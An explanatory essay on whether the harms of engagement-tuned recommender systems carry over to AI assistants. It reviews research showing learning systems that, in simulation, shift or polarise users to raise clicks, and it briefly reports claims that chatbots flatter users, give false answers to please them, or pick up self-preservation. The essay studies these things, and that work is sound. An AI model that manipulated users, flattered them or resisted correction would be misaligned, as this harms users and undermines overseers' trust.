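# Where the Recommender Precedent Fails for General-Purpose AI Assistants

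## The argument from recommender systems to AI assistants

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a user from a set of candidates. Recommenders choose posts for the Facebook feed, the next videos on YouTube and the products suggested on Amazon. Amazon launched the first large, widely known online recommender in the late 1990s, followed by Netflix in 2000 and the social media platforms in the 2010s. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a general-purpose system that answers in open-ended language and may use tools such as search, code or a browser.

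Writers on AI safety often cite recommender systems as a warning about AI assistants. They argue that companies built recommenders to predict clicks, then tuned them on commercial metrics until the software was in effect acting on its users to raise those metrics. If companies now tune assistants the same way, the argument continues, they should expect the same result. This argument is the recommender precedent. A looser parallel is common in policy debate. For example, *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) compares chatbots with social media to argue for outside audits and privacy law. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, compares how the two industries escape scrutiny, whereas the recommender precedent is a claim about what tuning does to software. Judging that claim takes some knowledge of how both recommenders and assistants work.

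### How a recommender orders a feed

The large platforms choose what to show users in much the same way. Narayanan (2023) pieced the procedure together from research papers, company statements and leaked Facebook documents in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. First, a fast, rough filter cuts everything the platform could show down to a few hundred candidates. Next, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate, for example by liking it or commenting on it. The model relies on the tendency of people with similar histories to react alike to similar posts. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years builds up a history of more than half a million videos.

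The third step turns several predictions into one number. Facebook's formula of 2018, which the company named "meaningful social interactions", had roughly this form:

score = affinity × [w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(reshare) × P(reshare) + …]

Each P is the predicted probability that the user will react in that way, each w is a weight that engineers set by hand, and affinity measures how close the user is to the person who posted. Finally, the software sorts the candidates by score and makes adjustments, such as preventing one poster from filling the feed.

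Changing the weights can reorder a feed even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reshare, post B has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reshare, and affinity is equal. In 2018 Facebook weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. Counting only those two reactions, A scores 0.13 and B scores 0.32, so B ranks higher. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5, which gives A a score of about 0.10 and B a score of 0.035, so A ranks higher.

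This argument rests on engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, viewing time or comments. Engagement is a proxy for what a company may want, such as advertising revenue or contented users who still come back next year. The company cannot trace either outcome to the decision to show one post to one person at one moment, but it can record whether the person clicked. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) point out that the software predicts clicks, while its makers hope to learn preferences, and that people often click mindlessly.

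### How developers make an assistant

An assistant begins as a predictor too. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee, describes how OpenAI made ChatGPT. During pretraining, the first stage, a network with 175 billion adjustable parameters learned from several hundred billion words of writing to predict the next word of a text from the roughly 3,000 words before it. OpenAI then trained it further on many thousands of conversations in which a paid participant played the machine and answered politely and helpfully, so that it would tend to answer questions.

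Developers then trained the assistant on human preferences. Thousands of people ranked possible answers by criteria such as accuracy, appropriateness and politeness. The developers used these rankings to build a reward model, a second model that predicts which responses people prefer, and adjusted the assistant so that its answers scored higher. Russell noted that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, used a variant in which the language model ranks its own answers against written principles.

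Since Russell's 2023 account, developers have put much more weight on tasks with checkable results, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. The assistant makes many attempts, software checks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The score does not depend on anyone's reaction, so this stage has no close counterpart in a recommender.

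An assistant's reward model resembles a recommender's engagement model in that both estimate how people will respond. But a recommender uses its predictions each time it builds a feed, so an engineer who changes a weight changes the feed at once. An assistant's developers use the reward model during training, and whatever the assistant learns from it is spread through billions of parameters, so nobody can simply look up how much weight the assistant gives to flattery.

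### The loop around both

Both descriptions should also include the developers who keep tuning the software once it works. They mainly use A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compare a metric between the groups. Developers keep the version that scores better, change something else and test again. This cycle, called the outer loop, can optimise a product for a metric even when no component of the product represents that metric as a goal.

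Narayanan describes an instance at Facebook. In early 2021 the company used surveys of its users to train a model to recognise posts that were "bad for the world", and used the model to push such posts down the feed. The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook released a weaker version. The feed retained more objectionable content because the company compared versions on a metric and kept the one that held it up, not because anyone set out to promote bad posts or because the ranking model planned to preserve them.

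The length of a test also affects which changes a platform keeps. Facebook found that showing more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, which it could learn only by running the experiment that long. Platforms run such long tests for a few important decisions. They test most changes for much less time, so the loop favours changes that produce quick gains.

Even short trials are hard to run in large numbers. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes the feedback from online tests as sparse and delayed, which makes it hard to use reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward that needs a great many trials. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) proposes replacing real users with simulated ones. *CORAL* (2026) automates part of the outer loop by having a language model do tuning that engineers have traditionally done. In A/B experiments on two large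 social platforms, this improved both engagement and efficiency. The language model decided only how the recommender divided its resources among its components, and extending the method to the ranking logic itself has not been tried.

Developers of assistants run comparisons of the same kind. OpenAI, for instance, tries candidate versions of ChatGPT on a small share of its users before a full release. The procedure is similar, but the result depends on how the company chooses between versions. A company that keeps the version with more return visits will produce a different assistant from one that keeps the version with more correct answers, and outsiders can seldom see how a company weighs the two.

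### Russell's claim about predictable users

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) gives the boldest account of what such tuning did to recommenders. He wrote that social media companies typically design their algorithms to maximize the probability that a user clicks on what appears. An algorithm can do this by showing people what they already like, but Russell argued that it can get more clicks by changing their preferences to make them more predictable, since it can then keep showing them the kind of post they reliably click on. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he reasoned, so the algorithm learns to move users towards the extremes. He then asked readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

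Whether an algorithm could find this strategy depends on the period over which training counts clicks. If it picks each post only for the next click, it gains nothing from changing the user for later. If it learns from a user's clicks over months, it does gain. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) argues that such long-horizon training creates a direct incentive to manipulate users. If the ranking model lacks a long horizon, the outer loop might supply one, provided its tests run long enough for changes in users to affect the metric.

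By 2023 Russell had put the claim more cautiously. He told the senators that theoretical analysis and simulations suggest that recommenders manipulate users in this way, citing the study by Carroll and colleagues, but he rested the link to political extremes on common sense. He blamed the platforms' secrecy for the absence of large experiments. Click records alone cannot settle the matter. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) explains that once an algorithm keeps retraining on its users' behaviour, an observer struggles to tell whether it has learned their tastes, whether their tastes have changed, or whether it has taught them new habits. Narayanan reports that users engage with less than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Rates this low are hard to reconcile with the strongest form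 of the claim, because they suggest that recommenders have not made people very predictable, but they are compatible with small shifts.

Russell relies little on recommenders when he turns to assistants. In the testimony he argued that language models learn to imitate human writers, who write in order to persuade, to sell or to win someone's affection, and that the models may pick up those goals along with the words. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reports that he made a similar argument about self-preservation. He comes closer to the recommender precedent in ERR's *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster, where he says that reinforcement learning has trained chatbots to please their users, even with false answers. Imitation and reinforcement learning need separate evidence, because an assistant that acquired a goal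 by copying people would be alarming but would not be evidence of what metrics do.

### Vendrov and Nixon on recommenders as an alignment problem

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people want from them. Vendrov and Nixon argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that recommenders are a good place to practise it. The most popular recommenders, they wrote, are optimised for metrics that are easy to measure but only weakly related to what users care about, and thousands of engineers work to raise those metrics. An aligned recommender would give more weight to what users would choose with better information and more time to think, and users would need less effort to steer it.

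Vendrov and Nixon's main reason for working on recommender alignment was that it would probably help align far more capable systems. Both kinds of system need to withstand deliberate manipulation, learn values from natural language, make good use of scarce human feedback, and explain their choices to people. Because recommenders already have so many users, researchers could test ideas on them and quickly learn which ones fail. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1 to 10% of the larger alignment problem, though Vendrov added that he had very low confidence that their numbers meant anything. They also thought success could be dangerous, because a well-behaved recommender might lead the public to trust AI systems to which the same methods no longer apply.

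This is a case for a research programme, not a forecast about assistants. In October 2021 the two added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders was quite weak, but said that their main argument did not strongly depend on it. This is reasonable, because two systems can share a technical problem whether or not either has hurt anyone. Anyone who predicts the behaviour of assistants from the record of recommenders, however, does depend on that evidence.

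As one remedy, Vendrov and Nixon proposed a conversational recommender, to which users could explain in ordinary language that they wanted to get fitter or see more of their friends. They saw language as a much richer way than clicking to tell software what one wants. Yet people who apply the recommender precedent to AI assistants expect the same problems in systems that users can already talk to in this way.

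### The argument in four steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the precedent runs:

1. Engineers built recommenders to predict what users would do, not to pursue ends.
2. Tuning against a metric made recommenders act on users in order to raise it.
3. Developers tune assistants in a relevantly similar way.
4. So assistants will probably come to act on their users to raise a metric too.

The argument depends on whether recommenders and assistants are relevantly similar. Both run on neural networks, belong to large technology companies and have vast numbers of users, but none of these similarities is a reason to expect one to behave like the other. Differences also have to be relevant. A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that may block an inference from one to the other, but many differences don't affect the inference.

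The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by Paul Bartha, describes Mary Hesse's 1966 theory of analogy. Hesse separated horizontal relations, the resemblances between two cases, from vertical relations, the connections among features within each case. For example, companies run A/B tests on both recommenders and assistants, which is a horizontal relation. If such tests led recommenders to act on users, that connection is a vertical relation. Hesse required the vertical relations in the known case to be causal. She also ruled out an analogy if properties essential to the known case turn out to be missing from the new one. Physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid, for example, and on Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

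Bartha thinks both conditions are on the right track but too strict. Benjamin Franklin reasoned in 1749 that pointed metal would attract lightning because lightning shared a dozen properties with the electricity in his laboratory, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. What counts as essential also varies with the conclusion. A box differs from a rectangle in many essential ways, yet the fact that a square encloses the most area for a given perimeter is a sound reason to conjecture that a cube encloses the most volume for a given surface area. Bartha's own test has two parts. First, the person making the argument must spell out how the shared features are connected to the outcome in the known case. Second, there must be no critical disanalogy, meaning a known difference that removes something the connection relies on.

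The entry also draws on the law of negligence, where the test applies to legal precedents. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill after a snail got into her ginger beer, partly because she had no chance to examine the bottle. A later court extended the principle to a firm whose careless repairs caused a lift to collapse. The principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its defects. The outcomes differed because the original ruling depended on the lack of a chance to inspect, not because a lift is more like a bottle of ginger beer than a crane is.

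A difference between two cases can also strengthen an argument from analogy. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and in that respect less like Antarctica, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars than for Mars today because cold hinders life. A critic who shows that assistants differ from recommenders must therefore also show whether the difference weakens the argument or strengthens it.

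### Where the five differences strike

For recommenders, the connection in premise 2 is that users' behaviour feeds a metric, the software can affect that behaviour, and developers keep the versions that raise the metric unless somebody notices a bad effect and accepts the drawbacks of removing it. A difference between recommenders and assistants matters if it changes one of three things: pressure (how strongly tuning favours moving the metric), means (what the system can do to move it), or correction (how readily people notice and fix the result). YouTube made a correction in 2012, when it stopped ranking videos by clicks, which had filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, and began ranking them by viewing time. Outsiders may find bad effects harder to notice in chatbots. Belli observes that researchers can collect what a social media algorithm shows on public profiles, while only the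 user and the company can see a chatbot's exchanges.

The evidence of harm is disputed, which casts doubt on premise 2. If tuning never made recommenders act on their users, there is no outcome to extend to assistants, and the similarity between the two tuning methods doesn't matter. The source of the content also affects premise 2, though less directly. Recommenders select what other people make, and those people adapt to the ranking. Narayanan quotes a former social media producer on Fox News's practice of posting divisive material because it drew comments. Some of what looks like software acting on users may therefore be publishers acting on them through the software. An assistant that writes its own answers has no such publishers behind it.

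Recommenders and assistants differ in two ways that concern premise 3. Recommenders learn mostly from clicks and viewing time, while assistants learn largely from ratings and task results, so similar methods may optimize for quite different things. The source of revenue also matters, through the outer loop, because a company that sells advertisements may keep a different version of the same assistant than one that charges for use.

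None of the five affects premise 1, which is doubtful for a separate reason. Software that sorts posts by the predicted chance of a click already pursues clicks in a plain sense, and its engineers intended it to. A weaker version of the precedent still holds, because the engineers did not specify the means of getting clicks, such as altering the user.

The remaining difference, the range of actions, threatens the step from the premises to the conclusion, because a system with other means might not respond to the same pressure in the same way. But a recommender can only rank items, whereas an assistant can argue, flatter and run errands, so this difference may strengthen the argument from the precedent.

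## What counts as emergent optimization

Emergent optimization is behaviour that reliably raises some measure, by means nobody specified, in a system nobody designed to raise that measure. Engineers design an ordinary ranker to win the next click, so winning that click is not emergent. If the same ranker came to raise its clicks over a year by making its users more predictable, as Russell claims, that would count, because nobody designed it to raise yearly clicks or specified that it should change its users.

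### Accidental influence and assigned goals

Every recommender influences its users. Someone who sees cycling videos for a month may take up cycling, whether or not that leads to more clicks. This influence is a side effect of prediction. It counts as optimization only if the system behaves as it does because the influence raises the metric the system is judged by.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) turn this into a test in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. If the same training process would produce a recommender that makes all the same choices in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences, then that influence played no part in shaping the real one. If any choice would differ, the recommender exploits what they call user tampering. Nobody can switch off a feed's effect on real people, so the test is mainly useful for thinking clearly and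 for simulations. It also doesn't show whether the influence is harmful, since some systems, such as collision alarms, are meant to change how people behave.

Emergent optimization also differs from pursuing an assigned goal. If a user asks an assistant for a persuasive letter to her landlord and it finds arguments she had not thought of, it is doing what she asked. If it also tried to get her to keep chatting, and its developers had never made longer chats a goal, that would be emergent. Developers assign goals too. When engineers train a recommender to maximise clicks over a month, a rise in monthly clicks is what they asked for, even if they are dismayed by how it happened.

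### Search inside the model

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define optimizers more narrowly in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. The trained network need not be one. If it is, they call it a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

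"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives a bottle cap as an example of a non-optimizer. The cap keeps water in the bottle only because a designer searched for a shape that would do so. A recommender could likewise raise yearly clicks without searching for ways to do it, provided that some process had selected it for that effect. This would be emergent optimization without mesa-optimization. The reverse can also happen. A network that learned to plan its way through a maze to the door its trainers had chosen would be a mesa-optimizer, but its goal would not be emergent.

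For Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not on its behaviour. Finding no planning inside a recommender would therefore rule out mesa-optimization, but the recommender might still raise a metric by changing its users.

This distinction also affects how a system is likely to behave in unfamiliar conditions. A mesa-optimizer would probably go on pursuing its own objective competently, whereas a habit that selection favoured may stop working. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution. Plants carry out routines that evolution selected, while humans also make plans, including plans not to have children. The recommender precedent requires only selected routines like those of plants.

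### Selection outside the model

If the model itself doesn't search, the selection must happen elsewhere. *Bridging Systems* (2023), a paper on ranking content to build trust across social divides, distinguishes four levels of optimization in and around a recommender: training, ranking, the engineers' design choices, and the efforts of users and posters to get what they want. The outer loop optimizes the design choices.

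Suppose a recommender shows each user two items in a row. Users click item A with probability 0.5, and seeing it leaves them unchanged. They click item B with probability only 0.4, but seeing it raises the probability of the next click to 0.8. Software that looks one step ahead shows A. Over two steps, the expected clicks are:

- A both times: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0
- B both times: 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2

Now suppose engineers build one version that always shows A and another that always shows B, neither of which predicts the second click. A wins an A/B test that counts only first clicks, and B wins one that counts both. With 1,000 users in each group, the gap of 0.2 clicks is nearly seven times its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance), so the test would almost always detect it. The winning version gets its extra clicks by changing users, although it plans nothing and the engineers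 may know only that it won.

B wins the test whenever it raises the next click above 0.6. At 0.61, the gain would be 0.01 clicks, and the test would need about 39,000 users in each group for the gap to reach twice its standard error. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can easily run such a test, so an effect too small for anyone to notice in a feed can still decide which version the platform keeps.

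Training can also find B without an outer loop, if it counts later clicks. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies the next step's reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Showing B is then worth 0.4 + 0.8γ and showing A is worth 0.5 + 0.5γ, so B has the higher value once γ exceeds one third. When γ is 0, training is myopic, meaning that it counts only the immediate reward, and A has the higher value. Reinforcement learning can try many strategies by itself, whereas the outer loop can only keep a version that somebody has already built, so an engineer would have to propose B for some other reason.

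Companies are now automating the proposals as well. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, *A/B Agent* uses a language model to propose variants, read the results of live tests and choose what to try next. It scores each variant by its gains on target metrics, minus a penalty for any fall in the "guardrail" metrics that the company wants to protect. In a test on video shopping, a measure of sales value rose by 4.829% and the guardrail metrics improved too. But the score leaves out any change in users that no metric records.

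*SAGE* (2026) describes a similar loop for a chatbot. Software analyzes past conversations and writes up to three new sets of instructions for the bot. Versions that do worse on checks for safety or sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) are discarded. The rest are tested against the current version for about 48 hours, and the one that brings the most users back the next day becomes the new standard. Each round reassigns users to versions, so a version can benefit from changing its users within those 48 hours, but any slower change helps its rivals just as much.

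### Experiments on simulated users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether an outer loop can bring out behaviour that the training inside it would not. They call an incentive present when a behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner that would pick up the behaviour with ample training, and hidden from one that still would not. In the two-step example, the incentive to show B is always present, but training on single clicks hides it and a test on two-step totals reveals it.

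One of their experiments has nearly the same structure as that example. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns the agent an extra half point immediately but loses it a full point on the next turn. The agents trained with γ set to 0, so they should have defected, and they almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, an automatic outer loop that repeatedly overwrites the worst-scoring 20% of agents with copies of the best 20%. In large populations with frequent copying, the agents often cooperated, even though the rewards were the same and each agent still learned only from its immediate reward.

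A longer view explains only part of this, because cooperation appeared even when the outer loop copied agents after every turn. The researchers suggest that an agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, and so is collecting the reward for that earlier cooperation. An ordinary learning algorithm with no outer loop also ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, from a starting point the researchers had set up to make this possible. Training on immediate reward alone therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

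Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in similar articles, and users visited more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, and used population-based training to select those that best predicted clicks. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Below 60% accuracy, however, there was less change with selection than without it, so only fairly good predictors seem to have exploited their influence on users.

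One remedy moves learners between copies of the environment, so that none stays to benefit from the changes it has made. This resembles assigning users afresh in each round of *SAGE*. The remedy largely restored short-sighted behaviour in the simpler experiments but failed in the news recommender.

In Krueger and colleagues' main experiments, the optimisation for long-term results came from outside the learner. Carroll and colleagues built it into the recommender's training. Their simulated users' tastes are points on a circle, and drift towards tastes the users expect the recommender to satisfy. Users at two places on the circle choose less randomly, which makes them easier to please. One recommender maximised engagement with the next item, while another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole sequence. A third also used reinforcement learning, but with a penalty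 for choosing items that would not have suited users' initial tastes or the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

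Without the penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement and drove users to one part of the circle, far from where they started. The items they ended up choosing were worth nothing to them by their initial tastes. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, though less far. Its training did not reward it for shifting users, so that much of the shift looks like accidental influence. Long-term reward explains the additional shift under reinforcement learning.

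Kasirzadeh and Evans show such a strategy in a simulation. Their algorithm recommends 30 political articles in a row to one of five simulated users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The "strong left" user initially clicks left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.1. Showing partisans an article from the other side makes them more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a probability of 0.75. They based this effect, in simplified form, on studies in which people became more polarised after seeing opposing views on social media.

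For partisans, the algorithm learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying the user's side. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the other side, which the user seldom clicked. It spent the second half collecting clicks from the now more partisan user. It did the same with partisans it had not encountered in training. It recommended what the user already liked to the centrist, whom opposing articles did not change.

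A crude rule earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the sequence and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the algorithm kept learning to manipulate when other strategies earned about as much reward. But recommending at random also shows partisans some opposing articles, so the crude rule benefits from the same effect by accident. The comparison therefore does not show how much manipulation increased the reward.

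Of these experiments, only those by Krueger and colleagues fit the full definition of emergent optimization. The other two teams trained their recommenders to increase total engagement over a whole sequence, so they specified the goal but not how to reach it. Their results are relevant to the weaker version of the recommender precedent, but they don't show whether a system will pursue a measure that nobody gave it.

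### Facebook's notifications

Facebook has used long-horizon training on real people. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's platform for reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls that paper the clearest public account of the infrastructure such systems need. Facebook used the platform to decide, among other things, which push notifications to send. The earlier software scored notifications much as the feed formula scores posts, which missed effects that appeared long after Facebook had sent the notification.

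The replacement treats one person's notifications as a sequence. It estimates the long-run value of sending each candidate notification and of dropping it, and sends it if the value of sending is higher by a large enough margin. Engineers rewarded the model for activity and interactions on Facebook and subtracted a penalty for each notification sent. The model retrained every day on the behaviour of people it had already served. In an A/B test it matched the old system at first and soon outperformed it, and Facebook adopted it for certain types of notification. A second model, trained on several weeks of data, decided what to send to people who run Facebook pages. It raised their daily, weekly and monthly activity without making the notifications worse. Earlier gains in activity had always made them worse.

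At least one large platform has trained live software on people's long-run behaviour. This does not show manipulation, because Gauci and colleagues do not report what the model learned to do. It may have learned to hold back notifications that would eventually put people off. The goal was also not emergent, because the engineers chose long-run activity as the reward.

The platform's design does show when looking ahead helps. Before training, a diagnostic tool checks whether any feature of the situation both depends on the software's actions and helps to predict reward. If no such feature exists, reinforcement learning has no advantage over estimating the immediate reward from each action. In a recommender, the feature could be harmless, such as how many notifications a person has had that day, or it could be the person's tastes. The tool does not distinguish between the two, and a model can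 use either to increase its reward.

### Invented users and myopic rankers

One objection to the three simulations is that the researchers programmed in the user responses that the algorithms went on to exploit. Krueger and colleagues say that the shift in their news recommender occurs by construction and call the model "extremely crude". Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive, and warn that real settings may differ. The simulations therefore support only the claim that, if people respond to items in these ways, standard learning algorithms can find and use those responses without being instructed to. Field evidence is needed to show whether people do respond this way, and how strongly. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

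A second objection is that many deployed rankers predict only immediate reactions, so their training gives them no incentive to change a user for later gain. Carroll and colleagues agree that recommenders have traditionally been myopic, although they describe long-term training as a growing trend. The objection is strong against the idea that a ranking model plans to alter its users, but weaker against emergent optimization, because an outer loop can select a myopic ranker for effects that the ranker does not predict.

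But a company's outer loop is a much weaker optimizer than the one Krueger and colleagues simulated. Their simulation could copy winners within a population of up to 1,000 agents after every turn, while a company tests a handful of versions for days or weeks. A myopic ranker tuned through short tests should therefore show emergent optimization mainly where changes in users affect the metric within days.

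### Pressure, means and correction

These results add detail to the three measures of whether a difference between recommenders and assistants matters. Pressure, which is how strongly tuning favours moving the metric, grows with the size of the gain, but only if training or testing runs long enough to measure that gain. In the two-step example, a test that stops after the first click favours A and exerts no pressure towards B. Pressure also grows with the number of competing versions, so automating the outer loop could increase it.

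Means are the actions by which the system can move the metric. They depend on people as well as software, because an action is useful only if someone responds to it. A recommender that could show only A would have no way to make the second click more likely, however strong the pressure. For the same reason, Kasirzadeh and Evans's algorithm could gain nothing by polarising the centrist.

To correct the behaviour, people have to notice it and then fix it. To notice it, they have to measure something other than the metric that the behaviour raises. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender that moved users furthest looked like the best of the three when judged on engagement alone. To fix the behaviour, they have to accept a lower score on that metric. The penalised recommender in the simulation had about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one, and a company that sells advertising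 might not accept that loss.

A single difference can push these measures in opposite directions. An assistant that can argue with its users has a means of influencing them that a ranked list lacks, but if its developers select only for correct answers to mathematics problems, that selection doesn't reward influencing anyone.

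## How strong the evidence of recommender harm is

People who say that recommenders harm their users may be making any of four claims:

1. Ranking raises engagement.
2. Ranking changes what people see.
3. Ranking changes people's beliefs or wellbeing.
4. Ranking changes people's preferences so that they become more predictable.

Field experiments support the first two claims well. Results on the third are mixed. The fourth, Russell's claim, rests mainly on theory and simulations. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next, because a feed can hold someone's attention for an extra hour without changing her mind.

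Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this kind of doubt in the comments under Vendrov and Nixon's post. The post had blamed recommenders for addiction, damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization, and Shah checked the four links it gave as evidence. Two led to news articles, to which he gave no weight. The third was a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and he did not see its relevance to relationships. The fourth concerned phones and cognitive capacity, and he asked why recommenders were to blame when email could as easily be the cause. Shah was not convinced either way about whether recommenders were a major problem. One of the post's authors replied that he had come to the same view of the evidence over the past year, and the two added their caveat.

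Shah also argued that without a clear problem to fix, nobody can tell whether a given change to a recommender will do good or harm. The author answered that some changes, such as ranking by what users would endorse on reflection, would probably help either way. Most of the large field experiments were published after this exchange.

### Engagement and the content of feeds

Some of the largest experiments on ranking ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported one of them in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton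 SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Meta, which owns both platforms, supplied the data and some of the researchers. It could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they published.

Switching people to a chronological feed cut their daily time on the platforms by about a fifth. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, people with the usual ranking spent 73% more time a day on the platforms than the average monthly US user, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more.

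The chronological feed also changed what users saw, though not always for the better. On Facebook, it showed 43% less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But it also showed 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources. Both uncivil and untrustworthy content were rare to begin with. Untrustworthy sources supplied about 2.6% of a typical feed, so the increase was roughly two more such posts in every hundred.

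In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out a flaw in Guess and colleagues' comparison. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election, so the control group used an unusually cautious algorithm for part of the study. Using a separate Meta dataset on news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

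This matters for the second claim. Guess and colleagues reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut that content by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have contained only about 22% less. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the changes did not cover the whole period. A surge of false stories after the election could also have hidden part of the drop. Facebook's normal ranking may still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but the difference was probably smaller than the experiment suggested.

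Courthouse News reports that the original team replied in *Science*, which published both papers. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Bagchi and colleagues note that academics register their plans in advance but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knows it is being studied could change its ranking to look better.

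In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so researchers could compare the two without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). The algorithm also promoted conservative posts and demoted posts by traditional media.

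Engineers on both platforms were aiming for the engagement results, so those results are not evidence of emergent optimization. The changes in content are more interesting, because ranking by predicted reactions can put more uncivil posts in a feed without anyone having decided that it should.

### Beliefs, feelings and wellbeing

Despite these changes in content, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in issue polarization, political knowledge or affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

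Two companion experiments changed the feed in other ways and reached similar results. One removed reshared posts, which cut political news by more than half and untrustworthy content by 30.6%. People knew less about the news as a result, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. The other reduced posts from politically like-minded sources. These posts made up 50.4% of the median user's feed, compared with 14.7% for posts from the opposite side. Reducing them had no measurable effect on polarization, extremism or belief in false claims.

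Switching from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic feed changed people's opinions. The table compares people who switched with people who stayed on the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 4.7 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 5.5 |
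| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 7.4 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 3.7 |

An index combining all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. If the feed had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. Neither party identification nor affective polarization changed significantly. The University of St.Gallen, where one author works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities.

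People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not change their opinions significantly. This matches what Guess and colleagues found when they removed the algorithm from people's Facebook feeds. People on the algorithmic feed had begun to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was off, so the activists' posts also appeared in their chronological feeds. Gauthier and colleagues think this is why their opinions did not change.

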